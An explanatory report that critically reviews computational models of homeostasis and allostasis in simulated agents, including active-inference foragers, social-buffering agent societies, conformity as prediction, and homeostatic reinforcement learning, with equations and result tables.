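| Learning what bodily signals mean | Yes | No |

In these models, "precision" means κ, the probability that a signal reports the correct level, rather than an inverse variance. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018) proposes that motivation sets the precision of prior preferences, and likens this to attending to one kind of outcome when judging a plan. So some theorists describe even preference reweighting as attention.

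### A fixed budget of attention

In August 2026, Grimbly and colleagues at the University of Cape Town and elsewhere published *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, which tests precision alone. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. Hunger and thirst worsen at every step and can kill it. Its third need is air, which runs down on water tiles, but running out can't kill it in this version. The agent also has a fourth internal signal that carries no information about any need.

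The four signals share a precision budget of 2.60. An agent with even attention reads each signal correctly 65% of the time. The attentive agent raises this to 90% for whichever need it believes is most urgent, which lowers the others to about 57%. A control agent uses the same split but gives the 90% accuracy to its least urgent need. Each agent played 100 trials on each of 11 layouts with each of 32 random seeds, and a trial counted as a success only if the agent survived all 60 steps.

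The attentive agent survived 0.414 of its trials and the evenly attending one 0.199. The control did worse than even attention, with a 95% interval of 0.108 to 0.181, so uneven attention alone doesn't explain the gain. The task was hard for all of them. A planner that knew the true workings of the environment survived only about 0.66 of the time, and on layouts with a resource six tiles from the start no agent survived at all. (The modellers left out a twelfth layout after seeing how agents behaved on it. Including it changes the survival figures to 0.378 and 0.174, which leaves the gap about the same.)

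On easy layouts, where hunger was the main threat, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that tracked its most urgent need (both scored 0.83). When the modellers alternated whether food or water was the more urgent need, the tracking agent did better by 23.5 percentage points. Tracking also helped when food could turn to poison as the agent stepped onto it. With a 2% chance of this, survival was 0.557 with tracking and 0.222 with even attention, but at 10% both agents nearly always died.

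To locate the source of the benefit, the modellers gave the sharpened likelihood to only one part of the agent at a time. When only perception had it, about half the benefit disappeared. When only the planner had it, survival on the five easy layouts was 0.865, at least as good as the full agent's 0.696, although this test had a smaller sample. A better estimate of the body therefore seems to matter less than how the planner uses the likelihood.

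The form of the score suggests why. According to the supplement, the reported runs scored policies by expected log preference alone, without the term for information gain. (It also gives the policy precision as 1, where the main text has 16.) Let c(s) be the log preference for a reading of level s. There are six possible readings, and a wrong reading is equally likely to be any of the other five. The planner's preference for one true level over another is then

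[(6κ − 1) / 5] × [c(s) − c(s′)]

The factor in front is 0.58 for every need when attention is even. When one need is attended, it is 0.88 for that need and 0.48 for the others. Directing precision at thirst makes the planner weight thirst roughly one and a half times as heavily, and hunger roughly 17% less. This holds only approximately for an agent that is still learning its likelihood. Even so, attending to a need in this planner has much the same effect as a stronger preference for relieving it.

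The results also depended on the agent's prior beliefs about what its signals mean. When the modellers made this prior much stiffer, late-trial survival on three easy layouts was 0.905 for the attentive agent and zero for the agent with even attention. Survival fell to 0.023 when the planner did not receive the sharpened likelihood. But the control that attended to the wrong need reached 0.492, so uneven attention helped in this setting even when it was misdirected. The finding that misdirected attention is worse than even attention therefore holds for the main experiment but not in general.

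### Attention and preference in the same agent

In October, Grimbly and colleagues compared both methods in a harsher version of the grid, with one food tile and one water tile, where lack of oxygen is now fatal. Each step in the water uses two levels of oxygen out of a maximum of six, and each step on land restores one. Each drink restores a third of the thirst range, so quenching a severe thirst takes three drinks. Three steps in the water would use up a full supply of oxygen, so the agent has to return to land between drinks.

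Precision works much as before, with 90% accuracy for the most urgent need and 52.5% for the other two. Preference reweighting scores food and water each at 15 minus the agent's estimate of its level of that resource, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the agent estimates its food level at 8 and its water level at 3, food scores 7 and water scores 12. The scores are log preferences, so the agent prefers finding water to finding food by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the estimated level of one resource falls below 1, the other resource gets a score of −500.

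Survival here means the share of a 120-step episode that the agent completed, so the figures are not comparable with those from August. Each agent ran on 11 layouts with eight seeds:

| Agent | Survival | Approximate steps | 95% interval for the gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | 67 | – |
| Precision | 0.83 | 100 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Preference | 0.67 | 80 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Both | 0.94 | 113 | 0.18 to 0.56 |

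Precision clearly helped, but preference reweighting alone may have had no effect. The comparison also favored precision. An agent low on oxygen can sense its oxygen level more precisely, but it has no oxygen preference to strengthen, because the reweighted preferences are for food and water tiles and no tile supplies oxygen. The comparison would have been fairer if the preferences had been over bodily levels, or if one of the tiles had supplied oxygen.

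The precision method had a further advantage because it changed the body's signals as well as the agent's trust in them, so a thirsty agent received more accurate readings of its thirst. On six of the layouts, Grimbly and colleagues tested a version in which the signals stayed at 65% accuracy and only the agent's assumptions changed. It still gained 0.33 over the baseline. That agent did well despite being overconfident about its most urgent signal, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from better information.

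Two other results suggest that these agents already estimated their bodily levels well enough, and that their difficulty lay in acting on the estimates. Precision reduced the agent's uncertainty about those levels by only about 0.0014 nats, where complete uncertainty over 11 levels would be 2.4 nats. When the modellers gave the preference-reweighting agent its true bodily levels instead of its estimates, its survival didn't change on any layout.

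### The 72 further layouts

Preference reweighting alone raised survival by 0.36 on the five original layouts where the baseline did worst and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. One explanation was overcommitment, in which fixing on a single need helps an agent that is failing but harms one that is coping. Grimbly and colleagues noticed the split only after seeing the results, so they tested it on 72 new layouts, with the analysis decided in advance. They used separate baseline runs to sort the layouts into hard, medium and easy groups of 24.

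The predicted benefit on hard layouts did not appear. Averaged over agents with and without precision, the effect of preference was −0.008 on hard layouts (95% interval −0.025 to 0.016), 0.059 on middling ones and 0.190 on easy ones, the reverse of the prediction. The prediction came from a pattern found by splitting 11 cases after the fact, and such patterns deserve little weight.

The hard layouts may have been too hard for the method to matter. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the baseline agent survived 0.083 of the episode, or ten steps, which is about how long a body with ten levels lasts if it never finds anything. Distance to the resources helped break the ties between these layouts, so the hard group probably contained many layouts with distant resources. The agent plans only three steps ahead, and if no policy it considers reaches water, a stronger preference for water can't change its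 choice.

Both methods improved survival across the 72 new layouts. Reweighting preferences raised it by 0.080 on average, and the interval for the gain from directing precision was 0.076 to 0.147. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, so reweighting helped more when agents also directed their precision. On the original 11 layouts, the separate gains of 0.27 and 0.11 had added up to the combined gain of 0.38. The new layouts are better evidence because nobody chose them based on how agents behaved on them, but all 83 layouts belong to one small task with one short-sighted planner.

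Grimbly and colleagues suggest using internal measures rather than survival figures to identify which method an animal uses, since either method can improve survival. On the original layouts, reweighting kept the most endangered need further from its fatal limit, by 5% of its range, while precision barely changed that distance. The difference was less clear on the new layouts, where reweighting also made agents less certain about their bodies and precision brought them slightly closer to the limit.

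### How preferences change what an agent learns

The October agents start with only a vague idea of what their bodily signals mean and learn by counting. After each observation, the agent updates its counts for that signal:

a ← a + η (o ⊗ q(s))

Here o is the reading the agent received, q(s) is its belief about the true level, and η is the learning rate. In effect, the agent keeps a column of counts for every level and adds the reading to the columns for the levels it thinks it is at. The agents with reweighted preferences ended up with different models of their bodies, even though the preferences C do not appear in this rule and no agent chooses actions in order to learn.

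They did so because they passed through different bodily states. An agent that promptly relieves its strongest need seldom reaches some levels, so the columns for those levels stay near their starting values. Suppose a signal is right 65% of the time and every count starts at 0.1. For a level the agent has never visited, its model gives the correct reading a probability of 0.17. After 100 visits, that probability is typically about 0.65. An agent that has visited eight of 11 levels this often, and the rest never, averages 0.52 over all 11. One that has visited only six averages 0.43, though both are equally accurate on the levels they have visited.

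Grimbly and colleagues found this pattern in a separate, longer run. Reweighting reduced the share of levels the agent visited by 7 to 12 percentage points and lowered the quality of its model over all levels by 0.021 to 0.040. On the levels it visited, quality rose slightly, by 0.008. In a smaller comparison on three layouts, precision caused no comparable drop, even though it enters the learning rule directly.

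Torresan and colleagues' agents with intermediate goals made a similar trade-off by keeping to one route. In a body, the states an agent neglects could be the important ones. An agent that keeps its needs well away from their limits gets little practice at reading its own signals near those limits, and a drought or a blocked path could push it there. Neither of the 2026 experiments placed a trained agent near its limits.

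## What changes when other agents are part of the environment?

Other agents change what an agent needs and what its actions lead to. The agents in the foraging experiments had their food and water to themselves. Khan and Lowe's agent needed company, but its friend was only a resource that turned up at random. A real companion has its own body to look after, so it may eat the food the agent was heading for. It also responds to what the agent does.

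### Companions, helpers and rivals

Living in a group makes it easier to find food, learn from others and avoid predators, according to *The power of interspecific sociality*, but it also brings competition and disease. For an agent that plans with the arrays described earlier, these effects belong in different parts of the model:

| Role of the other agent | Example | What changes in the model |
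|---|---|---|
| A need | Contact with a companion | C gains a preference for contact |
| A source of information | A companion flees from a predator the agent can't see | A has to cover what the companion's behaviour indicates |
| Help | A parent feeds its young | B gains a route to a better bodily state |
| A rival or threat | A stronger animal takes the food | The outcomes in B get worse or less certain |

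The same animal can fill all four roles, as when a sister provides warmth at night and competes for food in the morning.

A rival also makes B harder to learn. In the earlier glucose example, foraging raised low glucose a third of the time. If a stronger animal takes half of what the agent finds, the success rate drops to a sixth, and the risk of foraging rises from about 0.05 nats to 0.09. The agent can learn the new rate by counting outcomes, but if the rival changes its behavior, for example by learning to wait at the food, the old counts become misleading.

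*Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* treats social contact as a regulated quantity and proposes that past experience calibrates how an individual responds to changes in it. In hunter-gatherer societies, adults and older children hold or touch infants up to 90% of the time, compared with 18% in a Western sample. Western infants are also more likely to have long bouts of unsoothed crying, which would be unexpected if their need for contact had fully adjusted to the amount they usually get. Experience may therefore shift the set point for contact only part of the way toward the usual amount, though scheduled feeding could also explain some of the crying.

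In *Social allostasis*, Schulkin (2011) uses the term broadly to mean the ways social behaviour helps an animal regulate its body ahead of need. This report uses it only for cases where interacting with others changes a set point or a threshold. A bird that follows its flock to food benefits from company, but this doesn't count as social allostasis in the narrower sense if the bird regulates its energy exactly as it would alone.

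### Company and cortisol

The best-studied effect of company on regulation is *social buffering*, in which a companion's presence reduces an individual's bodily response to a stressor. Researchers often measure it through cortisol.

*Psychological Stress, Its Reduction, and Long-Term Consequences* traces this research to a study of infant rhesus monkeys raised with artificial mothers. The experimenters moved each infant to an unfamiliar cage for an hour. Infants had more cortisol in their blood when alone than when the artificial mother was with them. Later studies found the same effect with real mothers. In squirrel monkeys, both mothers and infants had higher cortisol after a disturbance if they were apart.

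Not every companion has this effect. When a squirrel monkey's mother is absent, another female may let the infant ride on her, but *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* reports that contact with this "babysitter" does not prevent a marked rise in cortisol. Yet in another species, an object that could do nothing for the infant lowered cortisol. The comparison crosses species, but it suggests that the infant's history with a companion can matter more than the help the companion provides.

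In horses, however, *Social buffering in horses is influenced by context* found that the companion's familiarity made no difference. *Social Behavior and Neurogenesis* cites a meta-analysis of rat experiments in which the size and even the direction of the effect could depend on the kind of stressor, its timing and the social setting.

Experiments with people often use the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges. Some have a supporter with them and others don't. *Social buffering by siblings in childhood and adolescence* reviews studies of children and adolescents in which an effective parent or friend reduced the rise in cortisol and sped up recovery.

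Evidence from wild animals is mostly correlational. Schulkin describes a troop of baboons in which females without strong alliances had higher cortisol, and he associates more grooming with lower cortisol. But a calm animal may also find it easier to make allies. Low rank doesn't reliably go with high cortisol. Schulkin argues that cortisol levels depend more on how an animal achieves its rank and how stable the group is than on the rank itself.

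A companion could buffer stress in two ways. It could make a situation less threatening, so that the body releases less cortisol, or it could raise the amount of cortisol an animal tolerates before its behaviour changes. Most of the evidence above shows lower cortisol, which supports the first mechanism. To show the second, an experimenter would have to find that animals with a companion behave differently from animals without one at the same cortisol level.

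### Regulation by a caregiver

A human newborn can't fetch food or a blanket. It can cry, but whether crying raises its glucose or temperature depends on what an adult does next. The adult's behaviour is therefore part of the infant's B array. *What Is Social about Autism?* describes how parents regulate an infant's nutrition by feeding it, and its arousal and temperature by singing to it and touching it.

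In the 1980s Myron Hofer called the mother a "hidden regulator" of her infant's behaviour and physiology. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* explains that Hofer and his colleagues, working with rodents, linked particular maternal behaviours to particular bodily functions. On this account, a mother regulates her infant in several separate ways, so a substitute could provide some of them and not others.

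Foals that abruptly lose contact with their mothers at four to six months have long-term problems in social behaviour and in cortisol and fat metabolism, according to *Affiliative behaviours regulate allostasis development and shape biobehavioural trajectories in horses*. Early care may set the parameters of later regulation, or the stress of the separation may have caused these problems directly. These results don't distinguish the two explanations. According to *What Is Social about Autism?*, the mechanisms in the child through which attentive care helps development are also unknown.

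### Bonds in a simulated society

In a simulation, a modeller can switch each mechanism on and off. Khan and Cañamero (2022), in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents*, built a society of six ranked agents that needed energy and social contact, three of which were bonded with one another. Earlier work by the same research group had modelled only one effect of company, which was that agents valued their bonded partners more.

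Each agent had a cortisol-like signal that rose when its needs went unmet and when food or good company was out of sight. Once the signal passed a threshold, the agent could attack others instead of grooming them. Grooming released an oxytocin-like signal in both partners, and the three versions of the model differed in what this signal did. In the control, it did nothing. In the second version, it raised the value of bonded partners, which reduced stress. In the third, it also set the stress threshold:

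θ = 0.5 × (0.5 + OT)

OT is the level of the oxytocin-like signal, from 0 to 1, so the threshold could range from 0.25 to 0.75. The other versions had a fixed threshold of 0.5. Khan and Cañamero ran every combination of version, bonds and food supply 20 times, for up to 15,000 steps per run.

Adding the moving threshold helped agents more than the change in how they valued their partners, which the researchers had expected to matter most. Agents with both effects lived 20–70% longer than agents with only the change in partner value where the food supply was constant, and 37–72% longer where it changed suddenly. Without the moving threshold, bonded agents were not significantly better than the control at keeping their needs satisfied.

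Khan and Cañamero attribute the benefit to a feedback loop. Agents groom each other while food is plentiful, which raises their thresholds. When food runs short, they can tolerate more cortisol before they attack each other, so the grooming continues. Attacks between bonded agents fell from 810 to 296, but the overall rate of aggression hardly changed. In the harshest world it was 14–18% in both versions, and agents with the moving threshold directed more of their attacks at outsiders.

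The reported thresholds also fit this explanation poorly. In six of the nine combinations of bonds and food supply, the bonded agents' average threshold was below the default of 0.5, and in one it was only 0.33. These groups lived longer even though, on average, it took less cortisol to make them stressed. The loop might still have operated in the early, well-fed part of each run, and agents that groomed more in that period did live longer, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.80. But an agent that happens to start near food has more time for grooming and a better chance of survival, so the correlations don't show that grooming prolonged life.

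### Three kinds of regulation in three worlds

Khan followed this in 2025 with an experiment comparing homeostatic, allostatic and social allostatic agents. Each run again had six agents with randomly assigned ranks. They moved around a 99-by-99-unit grid, could see only a narrow strip ahead of them, and died if their energy reached zero. The set points started at 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for social contact, on scales from 0 to 1. Agents chose between eating and touching using the same kind of rule as Lewis and Cañamero's robot, based on deficits and cues.

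The cortisol-like signal, CT, changes according to

dCT/dt = 0.005 × (E − S)

where E is the average shortfall in the two needs and S is the average availability of food and company. An attack also raises the victim's CT, by 0.3 times the attack's intensity.

The three kinds of agent differ in what the signals affect. In a homeostatic agent, CT changes only the speed of movement. In an allostatic agent, it also moves the set point for energy, I:

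dI/dt = −2 × dCT/dt + 0.001 × (0.7 − I)

The first term lowers the set point when stress rises and raises it when stress falls. The second slowly pulls the set point back to 0.7. The set point can't go below 0.5 or above 1.0.

A social allostatic agent has this moving set point and an oxytocin-like signal, OT, which grooming raises and which then decays by 0.01 per step. OT raises the level of CT at which the agent becomes stressed and may attack:

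θ = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−15(OT − 0.65)))

The threshold stays close to 0.5 while OT is low and is about 0.55 when OT is 0.5. It then climbs steeply, to 0.75 when OT is 0.65 and 0.95 when OT is 0.8. OT also makes differences in rank seem smaller, which changes how the agent values potential partners.

The three worlds differ in their food supply. The static world always has four food items. In the seasonal world, the number falls from four to one and rises again, changing by one every 2,000 steps. In the extreme world, it jumps between four and one every 2,000 steps. Khan ran each of the nine combinations 24 times, for 30,000 steps per run.

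Both kinds of allostatic agent lived longer than the homeostatic ones:

| Comparison | Average gain in life length | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allostatic over homeostatic | 13% | 0.3% to 26% |
| Social allostatic over allostatic | 19% | 7% to 31% |
| Social allostatic over homeostatic | 29% | 18% to 40% |

The gaps were larger in the worlds where food varied more. The evidence for the social agents' advantage is strong, but the interval for the effect of the moving set point alone almost reaches zero. The averages also aren't quite consistent, since gains of 13% and 19% would make 32% if added and 35% if compounded.

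Khan also measured stability, or how close agents stayed to their set points. Only the social allostatic agents were significantly more stable than the homeostatic ones, and they did not differ significantly from the allostatic agents. The comparison of lifespan used all 216 runs, but the stability test had 18 residual degrees of freedom, which implies only 27 data points, or three for each combination.

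The stability figures also have the moving-target problem described earlier. The life-length results don't, so they are the better evidence.

### What did the moving set point do?

Khan suggests that agents with a lower set point need less food when food is scarce. But no equation in the paper directly reduces an agent's energy use when its set point is lower, so the effect would have to be indirect. A lower set point reduces the agent's shortfall, which reduces its stress and speed. If moving uses energy, as in the 2022 model, the slower agent would use less.

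The set point also depends on changes in stress, not on its level. If CT rises by 0.1 at the start of a shortage and then levels off, the set point drops from 0.7 to 0.5 but drifts back to about 0.67 after 2,000 steps, even though CT has not fallen.

When the shortage ends, the set point can overshoot. If CT rises by 0.2, the equation would lower the set point to 0.3, but the limit stops it at 0.5. When CT falls back by 0.2, the set point rises by the full 0.4 and reaches 0.9. (This ignores the slow drift and assumes that the program applies the limits at every step.) The agent then builds up a larger reserve before the next shortage, which might help it more than eating less during the current one. To find out, Khan would need to compare it with homeostatic agents whose set points are fixed at, say, 0.5 and 0.9. The 2024 experiment also lacked this control.

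Neither explanation requires the agents to forecast anything. The food supply changes on a regular schedule, but the agents have no clock and no record of earlier shortages, so Khan's description of them as predicting environmental demands is too strong. They count as allostatic because their set points move.

All six agents in each society had the same kind of regulation, so the results don't show whether a moving set point helps the agent that has it or mainly helps its neighbours. An agent that eats less during a shortage leaves more for the others, which could raise the group's average lifespan while shortening the agent's own life. If so, a single homeostatic agent might do very well among five allostatic ones. Putting both kinds of agent in one society would answer the question.

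### What did the social signal do?

Agents in the merely allostatic condition already respond to each other. Loneliness adds to their shortfall, and seeing a valuable partner lowers their stress. An attack raises their stress, and if the set-point rule counts that rise, one attack with an intensity of a third is enough to lower the set point from 0.7 to its minimum. Interactions with others therefore change these agents' set points, which makes the agents socially allostatic in the sense used here. The experiment compares two amounts of social influence and doesn't include a condition with allostasis but no social influence.

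The social condition also adds the moving stress threshold and the altered perception of rank together, and Khan did not test them separately. Khan and Cañamero had tested a similar change in perception alone, but not the threshold alone.

The printed equations suggest that whether an agent attacks depends mostly on the threshold. The probability that a stressed agent attacks a partner of value V is 4 × (1 − V), so an attack is certain whenever V is 0.75 or less. Making ranks seem equal moves V towards 0, so it can't stop a stressed agent from attacking. It can affect how stressed the agent gets, but it doesn't always reduce stress, because it lowers the value of attractive partners as well as raising that of unattractive ones.

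Khan describes social contact as a buffer against future changes in the environment. OT itself is too short-lived to be that buffer, since it falls from its maximum to zero in 100 steps without grooming, while each level of food supply lasts 2,000 steps. An agent grooming others at an intensity of 0.5 would have to do so about once every ten steps to keep its OT steady. Any lasting protection must come from the habit of grooming, which continues as long as the agents stay calm enough not to attack each other.

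Khan reports average thresholds of 0.81 in the static world, 0.80 in the seasonal world and 0.449 in the extreme world, and interprets the last figure as greater sensitivity to an unpredictable environment. But the printed equation can't produce 0.449, because its value never falls below 0.5, even for an agent that has had no contact. The 2022 equation allows 0.449 but not the static world's 0.81. The program may differ from the paper, or dead agents may have been counted as zeros in the average, in which case the low figure would reflect deaths in the extreme world rather than greater sensitivity.

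The same error might affect another of Khan's arguments. He measured the variety of set points by their entropy and found more in social allostatic agents (3.82 bits) than in allostatic ones (2.83 bits) in the extreme world. He suggests that the social agents survived better because they explored more settings. But a dead agent's set point presumably stops moving, so if dead agents stayed in the data, longer survival would produce higher entropy rather than result from it.

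The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this combination of social mechanisms prolongs life in small, crowded societies with changing food supplies, but weaker evidence that a moving set point helps by itself. It doesn't show that homeostatic control in general fails in such societies, because Khan tested only one fixed pair of set points.

Adapting also puts no strain on these agents. Khan and Lowe had already noted that including the metabolic burden of stress can change which actions an agent selects. In a society, some of the strain could fall on the group. Saxbe, Beckes and colleagues (2020), in *Social Allostasis and Social Allostatic Load*, argue that wear can build up in relationships as it does in bodies, and that a group stuck in the same pattern of interaction may be one sign of it. Constant grooming in Khan's societies might be such a pattern, but the agents lose only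 time to it.

### Conforming to keep others predictable

Khan's agents respond to each other without predicting each other. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) instead use prediction to explain why people do what others expect, even when nobody would reward them for it or punish them for refusing. They propose that conforming keeps other people predictable, so the brain uses less energy.

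Their example has two people, Amelia and Bob. Amelia's energy use has two parts:

M_total = M_pe + M_other

M_pe is the cost of processing prediction errors, and M_other is everything else. Some of her prediction errors come from things that have no expectations of her, such as the weather. Others come from people who do. If Amelia does something Bob didn't expect, he gets a prediction error and may revise his model of her. He may then behave differently, and if Amelia can't foresee how, she gets more prediction errors from him. Putting these steps together gives

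M_pe ∝ |b − p|

where b is Amelia's behaviour and p is Bob's prediction of it. The closer she stays to what he expects, the less he costs her. On this account, the discomfort people feel at the thought of breaking an expectation is a learned warning about that cost. It is separate from concern for reputation, which depends on what others think of the person afterwards.

Theriault and colleagues acknowledge that the chain holds only on average. Sometimes an unexpected act makes another person easier to predict. If Amelia shouts "stop!" at Bob in the street, she surprises him, but she can be fairly sure what he will do next.

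It is also unclear how much energy conformity could save. Theriault and colleagues estimate that signalling between neurons uses about 13% of an adult's energy at rest. If other people's unexpected behaviour accounted for a tenth of that, perfect conformity would save 1.3% of the adult's resting energy use. They note that mental tasks barely raise the brain's energy use, which makes a large saving from any single act of conformity unlikely. They describe their equations as a simplified sketch and don't measure the energy involved.

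There is better evidence that predictability protects the body in other ways. In one cited experiment, rats received unavoidable electric shocks. When a signal preceded each shock, the rats developed half as many ulcers, and the ulcers were half as large. This shows that predictability helps, but not that it helps by saving energy, or that other animals' behaviour has the same effect as a shock.

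A society can be predictable and still harmful. *Active Inference and Social Actors* argues that when a social structure makes mistreatment predictable, as systemic racism does, the body prepares for harm that may or may not come. It releases cortisol in advance, and this preparation itself adds to allostatic load. Better predictions don't solve the problem, because the predictions may already be accurate. Sterling therefore recommends changing the social conditions so that the body has less to prepare for.

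### When preferences conflict

Theriault and colleagues say that conformity has to be balanced against needs such as food and safety, because someone who always did what others expected would neglect those needs. They don't give a rule for the balance, but a prior preference could supply one. Suppose Bob expects Amelia to let him eat first. Her energy starts at its set point and ends up one standard deviation lower each time she does. With a Gaussian preference, the penalty for giving way is 0.5 nats the first time, 1.5 the second and 2.5 the third. If the penalty for surprising Bob is 2 nats, she gives way twice and then refuses. Her willingness to conform changes with the state of her body, while her preferences and Bob's expectations stay the same.

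That example takes Bob's side of the conflict for granted. If both of them plan by expected free energy, both have preferences, and there may be no outcome that satisfies the two of them. Suppose there is one meal, and each has a preference of 0.9 for eating and 0.1 for going hungry. The risk depends on how they settle who eats:

| Arrangement | Amelia's risk | Bob's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
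| A coin toss decides | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Bob always eats | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

The coin toss gives the lower total, but Bob has no reason to agree to it, because each agent minimises only its own score. To make him share, a modeller has to give him a reason, such as a preference for Amelia to eat or a prediction that she will retaliate. Treating preferences as expectations makes the conflict clear, because Amelia and Bob each expect to eat the same meal and only one of them can be right.

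Amelia needs to estimate what Bob expects from her before she can foresee retaliation, or conform at all. She has to infer this from his behaviour, which depends on what he thinks she will do. Khan argues that simple hormone-like signals can replace much of this demanding modelling, and his agents do survive without it. But they have only two needs and very few actions, and they can't make agreements or notice when someone breaks one. A norm such as taking turns at the food requires at least some memory of whose turn it is, and it becomes an expectation in Theriault and colleagues' sense only when the agents can also predict what the others will do.

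## Is a prior preference more than a reward or a desire under another name?

Amelia and Bob both "expect" to eat the same meal, in the special sense active inference gives that word. Most people would say they both want it. A researcher in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, would say eating rewards them. For a body with a fixed set point, these descriptions lead to nearly the same mathematics. The remaining differences concern uncertainty, exploration and what it takes to change the agent's mind.

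### Reward as relief from a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body instead. Their agent has several internal variables h, each with a set point h*. Its *drive* is its distance from those set points:

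D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome K is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The idea comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that outcomes reward an animal by reducing its drives. The numbers n and m set the shape of the drive, and Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 to match how animals behave. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit. A snack that adds three units of food then has these rewards:

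| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 3.4 |

The snack is worth a lot to a hungry agent but punishes one that is nearly full, because it overshoots the set point. Severe thirst removes most of the snack's value. The agent also avoids risk. With a food deficit of 4 and no thirst, a guaranteed snack of two units has a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing has an average reward of 8.

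Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent estimates K, the food's effect on its internal state, from taste and calculates the reward immediately. Such an agent will find a calorie-free sweetener rewarding. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, as in active inference, an agent can therefore receive a good signal without being in a good bodily state.

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have a deficit. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an agent that receives a cue and, an hour later, a dose of ethanol that lowers its temperature. After the cue it can warm itself or do nothing. Each action's value includes the changes in drive over the next 24 hours, so the agent learns to warm itself in advance, though its set point never moves. If the cue then comes without the ethanol, the agent overheats. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) make the general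 point in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns from future drives may accept a larger error now to avoid a worse one later, and its behaviour will look allostatic.

### Discounting and death

Reinforcement learners usually discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. Each reward is the difference between two drives, so most of the terms combine. For any route that ends at the set point,

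Σ γᵗ rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

The agent can't change its starting drive D₀, so the only way to collect more reward is to keep the later drives small.

Suppose the drive starts at 16 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A route that takes the drive to 1 and then to 0 earns a total reward of 15.9. A detour that lets it rise to 25 before it falls to 0 earns 13.5. Without discounting, both routes earn 16, so the agent has no reason to avoid the detour, even if it passes close to a lethal limit. Keramati and Gutkin offer this to explain why animals discount future rewards.

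The argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent penalized at every step by the size of its drive would avoid the detour even without discounting. But under that definition, every step of life brings a penalty, and death ends the penalties. This may be one reason Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, found that rewards based on the change in drive performed best of the definitions they compared.

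The proof covers only routes that end at the set point. If the agent dies after w steps, an extra term remains, −γ^(w−1) D_w, which equals the penalty for staying at the final drive forever. Death is therefore no worse than living permanently with the deviation that caused it, so it can look better than a hard life.

### Learning to walk in order to eat

In early work with neural networks, Yoshida (2018) trained agents that learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables from one internally calculated reward. Later agents have simulated bodies with joints to control, so they have to learn to walk before they can feed themselves.

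Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, put a four-legged agent with eight joints in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplies one nutrient. The agent dies if either nutrient moves more than one unit from its set point of zero. The reward is 100 times the decrease in the nutrient levels' squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort.

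Once the agents were trained, the researchers gave every ball the same mixture of the two nutrients, so an agent could not correct an imbalance by choosing between colours. Real animals given the same kind of test compromise in several ways. Some get as close as they can to their target for both nutrients, some accept an excess of one equal to their shortfall of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. The simulated agents reproduced all of these patterns, which are known from locusts. They all had the same reward and differed only in metabolism. For example, agents accepted equal errors when their bodies could use a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other.

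The averages include only agents that survived the 8,000-step test. Agents of the first type also ate too much of the red nutrient when the food was rich in it. The researchers suggest that these agents kept collecting blue balls to relieve a blue deficit, as they had learned to do in training, even though the blue balls now contained mostly red nutrient.

This reward has the problem with death described above. An agent with both nutrients 0.9 units off target has a squared distance of 1.62, while an agent that dies because one nutrient reaches the limit while the other is on target has a squared distance of only about 1. The reward therefore favours that death over a permanently poor diet. The earlier example of hunger and thirst showed that a planner that adds up Gaussian penalties can make the same mistake. This suggests that the drive and the preference are closely related.

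### From a drive to a log-preference

Under a Gaussian preference, surprise grows with the squared distance from the set point, as the temperature example showed. If the drive is that squared distance, D(h) = (h − h*)², and the preference has precision π, then

−ln C(h) = (π/2) D(h) + constant

Moving from h to h′ therefore gives

ln C(h′) − ln C(h) = (π/2) [D(h) − D(h′)] = (π/2) r

The rise in log-preference equals the homeostatic reward times half the precision. For a set point of 37°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the precision is 4. Cooling from 38°C to 37°C then gives a reward of 1 and raises the log-preference by 2 nats.

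Keramati and Gutkin state the link more generally, proposing that evolution has given each species a distribution over bodily states, p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H)), which makes drive the same thing as surprise. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends their theory to a model of the basal ganglia, also interprets choosing and learning as reducing surprise. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) treats homeostasis as the primary source of reward. Friston, the founder of active inference, is a co-author of that paper, so he evidently doesn't regard the two approaches as incompatible.

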